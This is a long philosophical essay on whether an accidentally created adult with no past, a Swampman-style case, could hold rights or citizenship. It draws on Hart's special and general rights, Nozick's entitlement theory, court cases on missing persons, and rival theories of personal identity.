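# Rights and citizenship for a being with no predecessor

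## The problem: a person who appears without a past

Many of the things a person can claim depend on their past. A woman owns her house because she bought it, has a husband because she married him, and usually holds her citizenship because of her birthplace or her parents. Philosophers use invented cases to test how far this dependence goes, and the hardest cases concern people who appear fully grown with no earlier life. It is unclear whether such a person would have any rights or could be a citizen of any country.

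The best-known of these invented people is Swampman. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced him in a 1986 address, published in 1987 and reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson 2001). In the story, Davidson is standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree beside him. His body breaks down into its elements, and at the same moment, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica walks out of the swamp, and nobody can tell it from Davidson. It greets his friends in English, moves into his house and seems to go on writing articles about his subject, radical interpretation (how anyone could work out what a speaker means, starting with no knowledge of the speaker's language).

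Davidson used the story in a debate about meaning. Hilary Putnam had argued that what a person's words mean depends partly on how that person learned them, and Swampman has a brain just like Davidson's without having learned anything. Davidson didn't ask who now owned the house, but the question is fair because Swampman lives there.

### Replacement, branching and no predecessor

Swampman is a replacement case because the duplicate appears as the original dies. Only one candidate remains for the house, the marriage and the passport, so other people could carry on as before. Sydney Shoemaker imagined a society in which they do. Its members undergo what they call a body-change, in which a new body takes on the state of the old brain, and everybody assumes that the person survives. Wallace (2019), in *A Theory of the Relational Self*, quotes his description, in which the recipient owns the donor's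 property, is married to the donor's spouse, and holds the donor's offices and obligations.

Branching cases, in which the original lives on or two duplicates appear, are harder. The standard example is Derek Parfit's teleporter, which records all the information about a traveller, destroys the traveller's body and builds a replica elsewhere out of new matter. One day it malfunctions and leaves the original alive. Two people now seem to remember the same life, and Wallace asks whether either, both or neither is the spouse, parent and citizen that the traveller used to be. Answering "both" raises a logical problem, because if each is the very same person as the traveller, they are the same person as each other, yet one is on Earth and the other is somewhere else.

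Some entitlements are easier to preserve than others when a person is copied. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *New in Draft*, describes an artificial person, Shriya-1, who makes a nearly identical copy of herself, Shriya-2. He thinks the copy seems to deserve rights similar to the original's, and probably half of her money. Shriya-1's partner, Alaleh, also seems to be in a relationship with two people now. Both Shriyas can have a full right against mistreatment, but they cannot both have the whole bank balance.

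In all of these stories, somebody's house or money is at stake. The case considered here has no such person. Ruth Millikan quotes Davidson's passage at the start of *On Swampkinds* (2014) and adds a case of her own, in which a cosmic accident brings a collection of molecules together. Suppose such an accident produces an adult woman, Ines, who is physically human in every respect but resembles no one who ever lived. She speaks English and seems to remember a childhood, but nobody had that childhood, and no archive in the world contains a match. A predecessor is an actual earlier person whom a being is identical with, continues or copies. Ines has none, so hers is the no-predecessor case.

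The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* discusses Bernard Williams's character Charlie. Someone erases Charlie's memories and replaces them with accurate memories of Guy Fawkes's life. Philosophers can argue about whether he is Fawkes come back or Charlie with a strange set of memories. They can't have that argument about Ines, because there is no earlier person to put in Fawkes's place.

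### Identity, moral status, legal personhood, citizenship

Four notions run together easily here. Take identity first, since the word has two senses. Things are qualitatively identical so far as they share properties. In the example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity*, a poodle and a Great Dane are qualitatively identical in being dogs, and two poodles are more so. Numerical identity is the relation that each thing has to itself and to nothing else. It is what people are asking about when they ask whether the man who went into the swamp and the man who came out are one man or two. It obeys Leibniz's law:

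if x = y, then whatever is true of x is true of y.

A single difference shows that there are two things, not one. But the description has to include the time, because a person can change and remain the same person. A woman who sits at noon may be standing at one o'clock, but it is true of her all day that she sits at noon. In the case of the broken teleporter, the two travellers are in different places at the same time, so they are two things, however alike they are.

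A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake and can therefore be wronged. Clarke and Savulescu write in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) that harming such a being is always bad in at least one respect, and that anyone who wants to justify the harm has to take this into account. Many philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, the highest degree brings a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer, and people ordinarily assume that every adult human without cognitive impairment has this degree of moral status.

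Legal personhood is a matter of how the law treats someone. *Legal Personhood* (Kurki, 2023) lists the main ways lawyers define it. Some say that holding any legal right or duty is enough. Others require both rights and duties, which has the awkward result that infants are not legal persons. A third definition, dominant in civil-law countries, is the capacity to hold rights, a status the law must grant before anyone can hold a right at all. This definition suits Ines best, because on her first day she may hold no particular legal right and needs to know whether the law would let her hold any.

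The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Citizenship* (2006) broadly defines a citizen as a member of a political community who enjoys the rights and takes on the duties of membership. Theorists distinguish between the legal side of citizenship, the political side and belonging. The rights to live in a state and to take part in its government matter most for Ines, so citizenship here means full membership that includes both.

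Something can have one or more of identity, moral status, legal personhood and citizenship without having the rest. Suppose a merchant ship from Liverpool is lying at Charleston in 1850. Its anchor is numerically the same anchor that the crew raised in Liverpool, so it has identity, but it has none of the other three. An enslaved man unloading the cargo has full moral status, but antebellum law denied him the capacity for rights, so he could not, for instance, make a contract that a court would enforce (though many scholars, as Kurki notes, think the legal position of slaves was less clear-cut than people often suppose). The trading company that owns the ship is a legal person, but few people think it matters for its own sake, and it has no vote. A modern counterpart is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which received legal personhood in 2017, as Kurki (2022) reports in *Can Nature Hold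 Rights?* An English passenger on the ship has moral status and legal personhood but not American citizenship.

Citizenship is the exception, because it cannot quite exist without legal personhood. Anyone with a right to live in a state and vote there holds legal rights, and so is a legal person. The closest to a counterexample on the quay is a Charleston merchant's wife, whom the country counts as a citizen even though the common-law doctrine of coverture merges much of her legal personhood into her husband's. But she cannot vote, so she is not a citizen in the full sense.

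### The inheritance argument

With these notions in hand, the case against Ines goes as follows.

1. A being holds rights and citizenship only in virtue of facts about its past.
2. Ines has no past.
3. She could have another person's past only by being that person or continuing that person.
4. No actual person stands in either relation to her.

So Ines has neither rights nor citizenship.

The argument is valid. If its four premises are true, anything that could give Ines a right must lie in a past, and she has no past of her own and no way to get someone else's. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and there is some reason to accept each one.

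Premise 1 generalises from ordinary claims, where a person proves a right by producing a deed, a marriage certificate or a birth certificate. John Locke and Thomas Reid held related views. Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that it is used to assign actions, and their merit, to someone. Reid, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations". Reid's remark supports premise 1 less than it seems to. If identity is the foundation of rights, then whoever claims a right today because of something that happened yesterday must be the person it happened to, but it does not follow that every right begins with something that happened. Premise 1 also combines a claim about rights with a claim about citizenship. As the case of the English passenger at Charleston shows, a person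 can have many rights without citizenship, so an objection that frees Ines's rights from her past might not do the same for her citizenship.

Premise 2 should specify a time, because it is true when Ines appears but not afterwards. By that evening she has lived through an afternoon, and after ten years she may have a job, a lease and a number of broken promises. She will still have had no birth, parents or upbringing. The premise is therefore safest when it is limited to her first day or to the absence of those three things.

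Premise 3 relies on the point that seeming to remember a life does not give anyone a claim to it. A man who is convinced that he is Napoleon is not entitled to Napoleon's throne. Desert works the same way. Noonan, in *Personal Identity and Morality*, takes it as a platitude of everyday moral thought that only the person who did a deed merits punishment or reward for it. The premise includes "or continuing" because some philosophers think that requiring strict identity is too demanding. On the most popular accounts of how people persist through time, a later being is you if it inherits your beliefs, memories and preferences in the right way. Parfit used the case of a broken teleporter to argue that a person can continue in this way as two people, though identical with neither of them. If he is right, someone could have a claim on an earlier person's life without being that person, so the premise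 has to allow for that.

Premise 4 looks like the safest premise, and the notion of quasi-memory shows why. Shoemaker and Parfit introduced it to describe memory without assuming that the person who remembers is the person who had the experience. A quasi-memory requires, first, that somebody had the experience and, second, that the experience caused the present memory in the right sort of way. Swampman meets the first condition, because Davidson lived the life that Swampman seems to remember. He fails the second, because lightning arranged his brain without any causal contribution from Davidson's experiences. Ines fails both. There could have been a woman with the childhood that Ines seems to remember, but the premise is limited to actual persons because a merely possible woman never bought a house or held a passport.

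### Where the replies go

Defenders of network identity reject premise 4 for beings that replace someone. On this view, which Wallace has worked out, a self is an accumulating network of bodily, mental and social relations that lasts as long as enough of the network does. If Swampman takes Ines's place in the argument, premise 4 becomes the claim that no actual person stands in the right relation to Swampman. A defender can answer that Davidson does, because his friends, house and half-finished articles all remain, and only one man has taken his place among them.

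Those who hold a non-contingent account of moral status, on which status does not depend on the accidents of a being's origin, reject premise 1 instead. They can cite a distinction from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on moral status. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his child. One depends on his relationship to the child as its father. The other comes from the child's moral status, and a visiting Martian would have it too. Reasons of this second kind do not depend on special relationships or contracts, so they could still apply to a being with neither in its past. Noonan states a related principle, the "intrinsicality of moral status", according to which no relation that a sentient being has to another can take away its status. He counts this among the seemingly fundamental principles that the debate about personal identity has called into question.

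The appeal to narrow content answers a different argument, which someone might use to support premise 1. On this argument, only a being with a mind can have rights, and a being with no history has no thoughts, because thoughts come to be about things in the world through past dealings with them. Ines therefore has no mind and no rights. A past is needed here for having a mind, whereas in the earlier argument it was needed as the basis of a claim to rights. The argument draws on Davidson, who held that Swampman at first has no thoughts, though he was writing about self-knowledge and drew no conclusion about rights.

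Narrow content is the part of a thought's content, if there is one, that any exact internal duplicate of the thinker must share. Wide content is what the thought is about, so far as that depends on the thinker's surroundings or history. A philosopher who believes in narrow content can deny that thought needs a history, for Ines as well as for Swampman. Ines has no actual duplicate, but the reply requires only that a woman with an ordinary upbringing could have had exactly the same brain. Ines's thoughts have whatever narrow content that woman's thoughts would have had.

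## Which claims depend on a person's history

According to premise 1 of the inheritance argument, all rights and citizenship depend on the past. Ownership of a house fits this premise well, but nobody needs a deed or a certificate to show that strangers may not hit them. If that right doesn't depend on history, premise 1 is false as stated, and we need to know which of Ines's possible claims require a past.

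### General and special rights

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished special rights from general rights in his 1955 essay "Are There Any Natural Rights?", available in Portuguese as *Existem direitos naturais?* (Hart, 2022). A special right arises from a particular transaction or relationship and binds only the parties. Cristi (1994), in *Waldron on Special Rights in rem*, gives the example of a buyer who agrees to pay him $9.99 for an item, which gives him a right to payment from her and from nobody else. A general right holds against everyone and needs no transaction. Pomona College's *A Choice Theory of Rights* (2024), a set of lecture notes on Hart, gives the example of your right not to be murdered, which holds even against people who never promised to spare you.

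Hart found several sources of special rights, the clearest being a promise. Consent is another, as when you authorise a friend to run your affairs and so can't complain when she does. A joint enterprise can also create special rights, because people who have restricted their own freedom by following its rules can demand the same of others who benefited. Hart adds the relation of parent and child. The right doesn't come from the merits of the required act in any of these cases. If a man promises his neighbour to look after the neighbour's elderly mother, the neighbour holds the right, even though the mother benefits, and only the neighbour can release him.

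Hart reduces all general rights to one, the equal right to be free. Any adult capable of choice has a right not to be coerced or restrained by others, except to stop coercion or restraint, and may do anything that does not coerce, restrain or aim to injure others. Hart called this right natural because people have it as human beings, whether or not they belong to any society, and because nobody's voluntary act creates it. Both reasons apply to Ines on her first day. She is human and adult and, unless her lack of a history also deprives her of thoughts, she can choose.

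Hart also argues that not all rights are special. A lender who demands repayment points to the borrower's promise. Hart thinks the lender needs this justification because, without the promise, he would have no business telling the borrower what to do with her money. Invoking a special right justifies an exception to a freedom that both parties would otherwise have equally. So anyone who accepts that promises create rights also accepts a right to equal freedom that doesn't come from a promise.

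The lender's predicament shows that interference needs a justification. Hart argued that a right to interfere has to come from dealings between the people concerned and cannot come from the general character of either. Otherwise, he noted, a bigot could accept the principle of equal freedom and then offer a person's religion or race as a reason to interfere. By Hart's standard, Ines's having come from nowhere gives nobody a right over her, because it is a fact about what she is like and she has had no dealings with anyone.

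This answer depends on Hart's view of what "right" means, and he concluded only that if there are any moral rights, there is this one. He allowed that a moral code might consist only of commands and give nobody any rights, and he read the Ten Commandments that way. But a defender of the inheritance argument can't avoid his conclusion by denying that anyone has rights, since premise 1 assumes that people with ordinary pasts do.

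Hart thought that the holder of a right controls someone else's duty and can insist on it or waive it. He was therefore reluctant to speak of the rights of babies and animals, though he agreed that it is wrong to mistreat them. Strangely, a newborn with two parents and a birth certificate would then lack the general right that Ines has when she is an hour old. Readers who find this unacceptable may prefer the rival theory, on which a person has a right when someone else's duty would benefit them. Ines has the right on that theory too, since she benefits when people don't hit her. Neither theory makes general rights depend on a person's history, though what ultimately grounds those rights is a separate question.

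### Nozick on how people come to own things

Premise 1 is most plausible for property. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a thoroughly historical account of it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He preferred to talk about people's "holdings" and avoided the word "distribution" because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, the holdings in a fairly free society come out of many separate exchanges, with no central planner behind them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick held that a person is entitled to a thing if and only if their possession of it has the right sort of history. In a wholly just world, three clauses would cover every case:

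1. Anyone who justly acquires a thing that nobody owns is entitled to it.
2. Anyone who justly receives a thing from a person entitled to it is entitled to it.
3. There is no other way to become entitled to a thing.

Some people get things by theft or fraud, so Nozick added a principle of rectification. Suppose a woman carves a bowl from driftwood and sells it to her neighbour, and a thief takes it from the neighbour's kitchen. The carver was entitled to the bowl by acquisition and the neighbour by transfer. The thief isn't entitled to it, and rectification requires him to give it back. Who owns the bowl depends on how each person got it, not on who needs it most.

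Nozick never spelled out what makes an acquisition or a transfer just, and G. A. Cohen pressed the point with an example. A rolling pin rolls downhill from one man's kitchen into another's, where the second man innocently mistakes it for one he lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, so Cohen thought Nozick would have to let the second man keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Cohen misread Nozick. On its reading, a transfer has to be the kind of event that conveys a title, such as an informed and voluntary exchange, so an accident doesn't qualify even if nobody acts unjustly.

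Suppose Ines comes into existence by accident, wearing a gold ring that she remembers as a present from her grandmother, and the gold came from a nearby jeweller's shop. By the reasoning about the rolling pin, the gold still belongs to the jeweller. If it came from ground that nobody owned, Ines might acquire it by keeping the ring on. In both cases, her memory of the gift doesn't affect who owns the gold.

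The same reasoning can't extend to her body. If the accident that formed her used carbon from a farmer's hay, few people would conclude that the farmer owns part of her body. Nozick in particular could not accept that conclusion, since he objected to redistributive taxation because it makes other people part-owners of the taxpayer.

Even Nozick's theory allows a claim that doesn't depend on what the claimant has done. He adopted Locke's proviso that people who acquire things must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone left without enough has a complaint against acquisitions that were otherwise just. Ines arrives in a world where other people already own most of what she could use. Whether she has a complaint depends on how their ownership affects her, not on whether she has bought, made or been promised anything.

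### Sorting the claims

The table below sorts nine entries by what they depend on. Punishment is a liability rather than a claim, but it depends on the past in much the same way.

| Claim or liability | What it rests on | Ines on her first day | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from assault | No transaction or relationship | Has it | Keeps it |
| Aid in an emergency | Need; in law, often a relationship or the rescuer's part in causing the danger | Has a moral claim, but perhaps no legal one | Can gain legal claims, for instance on a spouse |
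| A house | Purchase, gift or inheritance | Lacks it | Could buy one when she has the money |
| A marriage | Consent exchanged with a particular person | Lacks it | Could marry |
| Parenthood | Bearing, fathering or adopting a particular child | Lacks it | Could bear or adopt a child |
| A pension | Often, years of work or contributions | Lacks it | Might need decades |
| A medical licence | Skill, as shown by training and examinations | Lacks it, but may have the skill | Could get one if regulators accept other evidence |
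| A debt owed to her | A loan, sale or promise | Lacks it | Could acquire one within minutes |
| Punishment | An offence she committed | Not liable | Liable if she offends |

A claim to emergency aid is less secure than a claim to freedom from assault. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2015) describes how a legal duty to act can rest on a special relationship, most commonly between parent and child, spouses, or employer and employee, often because one person depends on the other. A duty to rescue can also fall on someone who put the victim in danger. Suppose Ines appears in a deep river while a man watches from the bank. He isn't related to her and didn't put her there, so where the law requires a link of this kind, he may have no legal duty to throw her a rope. If he had knocked her in, that could be enough to give him a duty, even if they had no earlier history.

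Most people would say he ought to throw the rope in any case, because she is drowning and throwing it would take him almost no effort. But it is unclear whether Hart's general right includes a right to the rope, because it is a right against interference and the man on the bank isn't interfering with anybody. A theory that bases rights on important interests would make the claim easier to defend. Either way, her need is a fact about her present situation, so if the claim rests on need, she doesn't lose it by having no past.

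The medical licence is a harder case because it certifies both that a doctor is competent and that she completed a certain training. Suppose the accident gave Ines the knowledge and manual skill of an excellent surgeon. She never attended medical school, so it would be false to certify that she had. But if the training matters only as evidence of skill, regulators could look for other evidence, such as a long examination followed by supervised operations.

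Examiners would have good reason to be slow to accept Ines as a surgeon. An examination tests a small part of what a surgeon needs to know, and examiners normally rely on years of training to have covered the rest. Ines has had no such training. She could know the heart perfectly and still have nonsensical beliefs about anaesthetics, because the way she formed had no connection to the facts of medicine. A year of supervised practice would supply some of the missing evidence, as well as a year of training.

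Many pensions depend on decades of contributions. Ines can make these if she appears with the body of a woman of twenty-five, but with the body of a woman of seventy she won't live long enough. She could ask for a benefit based on need or old age instead, but then somebody has to decide how old she is. By the calendar she is a day old. If an age limit is meant to pick out people who can no longer easily work, her physical condition seems a better guide than her birth date. The same goes for rules that use a birth date to pick out adults.

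An apparent memory can't make someone a parent or make her guilty of a crime. Ines may remember a son and miss him badly, but he never existed, so there is nobody for her to have custody of. If she remembers robbing a bank that never existed, she may sincerely confess, but she is still innocent. Having no past deprives her of some benefits, but it also means she starts out without debts, convictions or broken promises.

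All this suggests a narrower version of premise 1, that a being holds *special* rights only because of facts about its past or its relationships. This version is nearly true by definition, and it no longer supports the conclusion that Ines has no rights. It does mean that she has no house, marriage or pension on her first day, and no citizenship by birth if a country requires birth in a certain place or to certain parents.

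### Losing the proof of a past

Some people have a past but can't prove it. Officials also sometimes treat a person's past as over while the person is still alive. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Scott v. McNeal* (1894), Moses H. Scott had disappeared in March 1881 from his home in Thurston County, then in Washington Territory. Seven years later Mary Scott, who held an unpaid court judgment against him, asked the local probate court to appoint an administrator for his estate. The court heard witnesses who believed that someone had murdered him around the time he disappeared. It then declared him "dead to all legal intents and purposes" and put his death at about 25 March 1888, less than a month before its order.

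The administrator sold Scott's land at auction for $301.50 and used the money to pay off Scott's mortgage. The buyer resold the land for $800 to the McNeals, who moved onto it and improved it. Scott came back in July 1891 and sued for his land, but he lost in the state courts, which thought fairness favoured the McNeals.

The Supreme Court ruled for Scott. A probate court has power only over the estates of dead people, and Scott was alive, so its orders were void and the buyer at the auction got no valid title against him. Taking his land under those orders deprived him of property without due process of law. The Court relied on a long line of cases, including an 1861 Massachusetts decision that treated seven years' absence as only evidence of death, which is rebutted if the person turns out to be alive. New York's highest court had treated a probate judge's finding of death as conclusive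 in 1875, by a bare majority, but the Supreme Court declined to follow it.

A federal court in New York had reached a similar result in *Lavin v. The Emigrant Industrial Savings Bank* (1880). The depositor had left Rhode Island for California. According to the court, he married there, had children and wrote to nobody in the east. Rhode Island law let a court administer the estate of anyone absent for three years without proof of being alive. The bank paid his money to an administrator, and in 1879 he came home. The court held that this payment was no defence against his claim.

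The law limits its protection of absent owners. The U.S. Supreme Court later upheld an 1885 Pennsylvania statute that provided for the property of people missing for at least seven years. So a past transaction doesn't guarantee a right forever, and a legislature may set up a fair procedure for dealing with a living person's property. Louisiana's code, which the Court described in Scott's case, was meant to do this while preserving what the absent owner was due. A curator looked after the property, and an owner who returned at any time recovered it or the proceeds of its sale.

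A person can also have a right but be unable to afford to prove it. The narrator of Skillman's *A Living Dead Man* (1897), a comic retelling of Scott's case, advises other dead men against coming back to life unless they have "a barrel of money".

Scott needed only to establish who he was, because the events that gave him the land had already happened. A man who wakes in hospital with no memory and no papers is worse off, since he can't say what to look for. But he may still own a house somewhere, and if someone found his fingerprints in an old file, he could recover the house, his marriage and his citizenship. Even a complete record of the past would not help Ines, because she never had a house, a husband or a birthplace.

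On her first morning, though, the hospital can't tell the two of them apart. Ines gives a name, describes a childhood and names a street, and none of it checks out, which might also happen with a confused patient. Staff can reasonably assume that she has an undiscovered past, even though she doesn't. They should search for it, but they shouldn't make everything she needs wait for a search that will never succeed.

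### Acquiring a past

Once premise 2 stops being true of Ines, she can acquire special rights quickly. Suppose she forms at nine o'clock in a field next to a common where anyone may pick blackberries. A farmer lends her a coat, and she promises to return it by evening, which gives him a special right against her. She fills a basket with berries, which become hers by acquisition. At eleven she sells half of them to a walker who has no change and promises to pay her on the way back, so she has a right to his payment. Around noon a boy runs off with the rest, so he owes her the berries or a replacement. These events involve all three of Nozick's principles and both sides of a promise, and none of them requires her to have been born.

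A person with no upbringing can make a promise, even though she never learned what promising is. She speaks English, knows what the farmer expects of her and can decide to do it. If he asks whether she'll bring the coat back and she says yes, he has as much reason to rely on her as on any stranger. Anyone who denies that she has promised has to deny that she understands what she said, and that claim about her mind needs an argument beyond her lack of an upbringing.

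Time can also give Ines claims on a whole society. Hart thought the duty to obey the law rests mainly on the joint enterprise described above, in which people who have kept the rules can require the same of others who benefited from their restraint. Once Ines has paid her taxes and stopped at red lights for a few years, she too can demand that her neighbours do their part. This doesn't yet amount to citizenship, because a foreign resident can make the same demand, but it does give her a relationship with the people around her that she lacked when she arrived.

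The narrower version of premise 2, that Ines had no birth, parents or upbringing, is still true, but it rules out only claims that depend on those things, such as inheritance from a parent or citizenship by birth. It is irrelevant to the coat and the blackberries.

### What a maker would owe

So far nobody has been responsible for Ines. If someone had made her on purpose, she would have had a relationship with that person from the start. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued in "A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences" (2015) that people who create beings with minds like ours would probably owe them more than they owe human strangers. They compared these extra duties to those of a parent to a child or a god to its creatures. The ordinary grounds of a duty to rescue also support such duties, because a made person depends on her maker at first and the maker put her in a position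 where she needs help.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that making someone can itself be wrong. Their example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. The company that builds her starts by averaging brain scans from thousands of volunteers, so she doesn't match any one of them. It then spends millions of years of her subjective time testing and altering her to make her safe and useful.

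Bradley and Saad list several ways in which creating Emma differs from having a child. The company makes Emma for its own purposes and doesn't plan to love her. It can foresee that it will harm her, mostly not for her benefit, and that the harms will be far greater than those in a typical human life. It may have to create and destroy many versions of her. A company has no welfare of its own, so making Emma doesn't enrich its life as raising a child can enrich a parent's. It also can't appeal to the freedom that protects parents' choices, because it accepts that Emma may endanger other people. Bradley and Saad conclude that these features together make it plausible that the company wronged her.

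These features don't all matter equally. Farmers have often had children partly because they needed help with the work, and we don't usually think they wronged the children by having them. A foundation that made Ines out of scientific curiosity and then looked after her well would also share some of the company's features, and it is hard to see what she could complain of. In Emma's case, the foreseen harm matters most. The argument therefore counts against some ways of making people, but it doesn't show that making a person is always wrong.

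A maker might answer that Ines's life already compensates her for her work. Suppose her life is good, but her maker would have created her only if he planned to have her work for him unpaid for ten years. It seems odd for her to complain about an arrangement without which she wouldn't exist.

This objection has some force against the complaint that he wronged Ines by making her. If a life with ten years of unpaid work is still well worth living, it is hard to say that creating her made her worse off, since otherwise she would not exist. Bradley and Saad allow that someone can be wronged without being harmed, for example by a reckless risk that turns out well. Ines could therefore still have a complaint, but it would be harder to establish.

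The objection is much weaker as a defence of what the maker does next. Once Ines exists, her alternative to working unpaid is to be paid or to leave. Parents who gave their daughter a happy childhood can't take her wages when she is thirty just because she would never have been born without them. The maker also can't treat her existence as one side of a bargain, because there was nobody to bargain with before she existed. She may owe him some gratitude, but that doesn't give him a right to ten years of her labour.

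None of this helps Ines as she actually is, because she came about by accident and has no maker to claim against. An abandoned baby at least has parents who have failed in a duty to it. Everyone has a duty not to attack Ines, and anyone who finds her freezing in the field should help her. But no particular person has to find her a bed for the night unless they volunteer or the state gives them the job.

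## Taking over the identity of an earlier person

Ines wouldn't need to build up her claims one promise at a time if an earlier person's past already belonged to her. If she turned out to be a missing heiress, for example, she would already own a house. But according to premises 3 and 4 of the inheritance argument, Ines could have another person's past only by being or continuing that person, and she neither is nor continues any actual person. To test these premises, we need to know what it takes to be or continue someone. Philosophers disagree about that, and their theories give very different answers about copies, though not about Ines.

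### Psychological continuity and its cause

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written on personal identity since the early twentieth century think that people persist because their mental lives continue. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) states this view precisely. A woman has a direct psychological connection with herself yesterday if she remembers yesterday's lunch, posts a letter she decided yesterday to post, or still holds a belief she held then. She is *strongly connected* with her earlier self if there are enough of these connections. Parfit thought that at least half the number that hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life would be enough. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connections.

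Parfit needed the chain because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connection isn't transitive. A woman of sixty may have few direct connections with herself at twenty, but she has plenty with herself last week, who had plenty with herself the week before, and so on back. On Parfit's criterion, a person X today is the same person as an earlier person Y if and only if

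1. X is psychologically continuous with Y,
2. this continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. it has not branched, so that nobody else now continues Y in the same way.

The second condition has three versions. On the narrow version, the continuity must have its normal cause, which includes the survival of enough of the brain. On the wide version any reliable cause will do, and on the widest version any cause at all. If a teleporter destroys a traveller and builds a replica out of new matter, the traveller dies on the narrow version and survives on the other two. Parfit thought we needn't choose between them. He compared this case to that of a blind man whose artificial eyes send reliable signals down the optic nerve, which he thought was just as good as seeing, even if we refused to call it that.

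Swampman fails even the widest version, since Davidson's experiences did not cause Swampman's apparent memories. One of Parfit's examples shows why the cause matters. A climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and a companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but he isn't remembering it, because people never retain their last few experiences before being knocked unconscious in this way. His apparent memory comes from what his companion told him.

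So a scanned replica may be the same person as the traveller, but a coincidental duplicate is somebody new. If that is right, premise 4 is true of Swampman as well as Ines, unless his place among Davidson's friends can make up for the missing causal link to Davidson, as defenders of network identity believe.

### Animalism and the closest continuer

Animalists think that each of us is a human organism and lasts as long as the organism does. On this view, survival doesn't depend on memory or character, so a person could once have been an embryo and could survive in a permanent vegetative state. A teleporter that replaces its passengers with replicas kills them, however good the replicas are. If the original lives on beside a copy, the original is still the same person and the copy is someone else.

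Transplants are harder for animalists. Suppose surgeons move a thief's cerebrum, the part of the brain most responsible for memory and thought, into another body and keep the thief's old body alive. The man with the cerebrum remembers the theft and looks forward to spending the money. An animalist would say that he hasn't stolen anything and that the thief is the unconscious man left behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Olson, a leading animalist, allows that responsibility and other practical matters may follow psychological continuity instead of identity. An animalist who takes this view can blame the man with the cerebrum, and perhaps let him keep the thief's house. But then identifying the original animal isn't enough to determine who owns the house.

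Cleeveley (2024) tries to keep both verdicts on whether a traveller survives the teleporter by proposing that two thinkers are in the same place, a human animal and a person in Locke's sense (a being that can think of itself as the same thinker at different times). The word "I" can refer to either, so the traveller would survive in one sense of "I" and not in the other.

Nozick proposed a different theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). On his view, a later being is you if it grew causally out of you, is close enough to you, and is closer to you than anything else that exists at the time. He illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who scattered when the Nazis came to power. In his hypothetical case, a few members reach Istanbul, keep meeting there and believe that the others are dead. They can reasonably call themselves the Vienna Circle. If they then learn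 that a larger group has been meeting in America, they have to admit that that group has the better claim to the name.

A replica can therefore be the traveller if the teleporter destroys the original, because nobody else is closer. If the original walks out of the booth, he is closer, since he has the old body as well as the memories. If the teleporter destroys him and makes two equally good replicas, neither is him. Swampman isn't a candidate for being Davidson, because he didn't grow out of him.

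An odd consequence of Nozick's closest continuer theory is that who you are can depend on somebody you have never met. A replica who wakes up on Mars might own the traveller's house in Leeds, but if the signal also reached a second machine on Venus, he owns nothing. He couldn't find out which by examining himself. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that the theory rules out fission (one becoming two) for persons but allows it for human beings, which can make "person" look like a merely practical notion. Slors defends the theory as a genuine metaphysical one, on which identity depends partly on facts outside the person.

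Parfit's third condition has a similar consequence. You survive if surgeons transplant one half of your brain and destroy the other, but not if they transplant each half into a different head, even though that saves more of your brain.

### Parfit and Walker on branching

Parfit accepted this result about identity but argued that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your memories, character and plans. If only one had woken up, you would have survived, and the second person takes nothing away from the first. So each has what makes survival worth wanting, though neither is you. Parfit concluded that psychological connectedness or continuity is what matters, whatever its cause.

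In Parfit's story of the broken teleporter, the machine damages the original man's heart and leaves him a few days to live. His replica on Mars tries to console him by promising to look after his children and finish his book. Parfit thought that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival. His claim concerns what the dying man has reason to care about. The man can be glad that the replica will carry on his life and still leave open whether the replica should get his house.

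In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker (2011) goes further and defends a kind of identity that can branch. He compares a person to a play. A manuscript in Shakespeare's handwriting is a *token*, a particular object. The play is a *type*, and every accurate copy is another token of it. If the manuscript has lost its last two pages and an assistant's copy is complete, a reader who can keep only one should choose the copy. Walker then imagines that you will have a stroke tonight that will ruin your memory and impair your intelligence. Aliens can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, but only one body may survive. Most people he has asked would choose the replica.

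Since a type can have many tokens at once, one person can become two. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that a theory that forbids this is deeply problematic, especially for criminal punishment. If a murderer who splits in two ceases to exist, the two people who result are innocent. Walker also rejects David Lewis's account of branching, in which two people shared the original's body all along.

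If the copy and the original are the same person only in the sense that two paperbacks are the same novel, the comparison with plays does not by itself show that one must pay the other's debts. Two paperbacks of the same novel can have different owners, and one can get wet without the other.

| Theory | Scanned replica replaces the traveller | Traveller and replica both live | Swampman replaces Davidson |
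|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, narrow | Someone new | The original is the traveller | Someone new |
| Psychological continuity, wide or widest | The traveller | Strictly, neither is the traveller | Someone new |
| Animalism | Someone new | The original is the traveller | Someone new |
| Closest continuer | The traveller, if close enough | The original is the traveller | Someone new |
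| Parfit on what matters | About as good as survival | Both have what matters | Lacks it, since no cause links them |
| Walker's types | Same type, new token | Two tokens of one type | Same type only if a type needs no common source |

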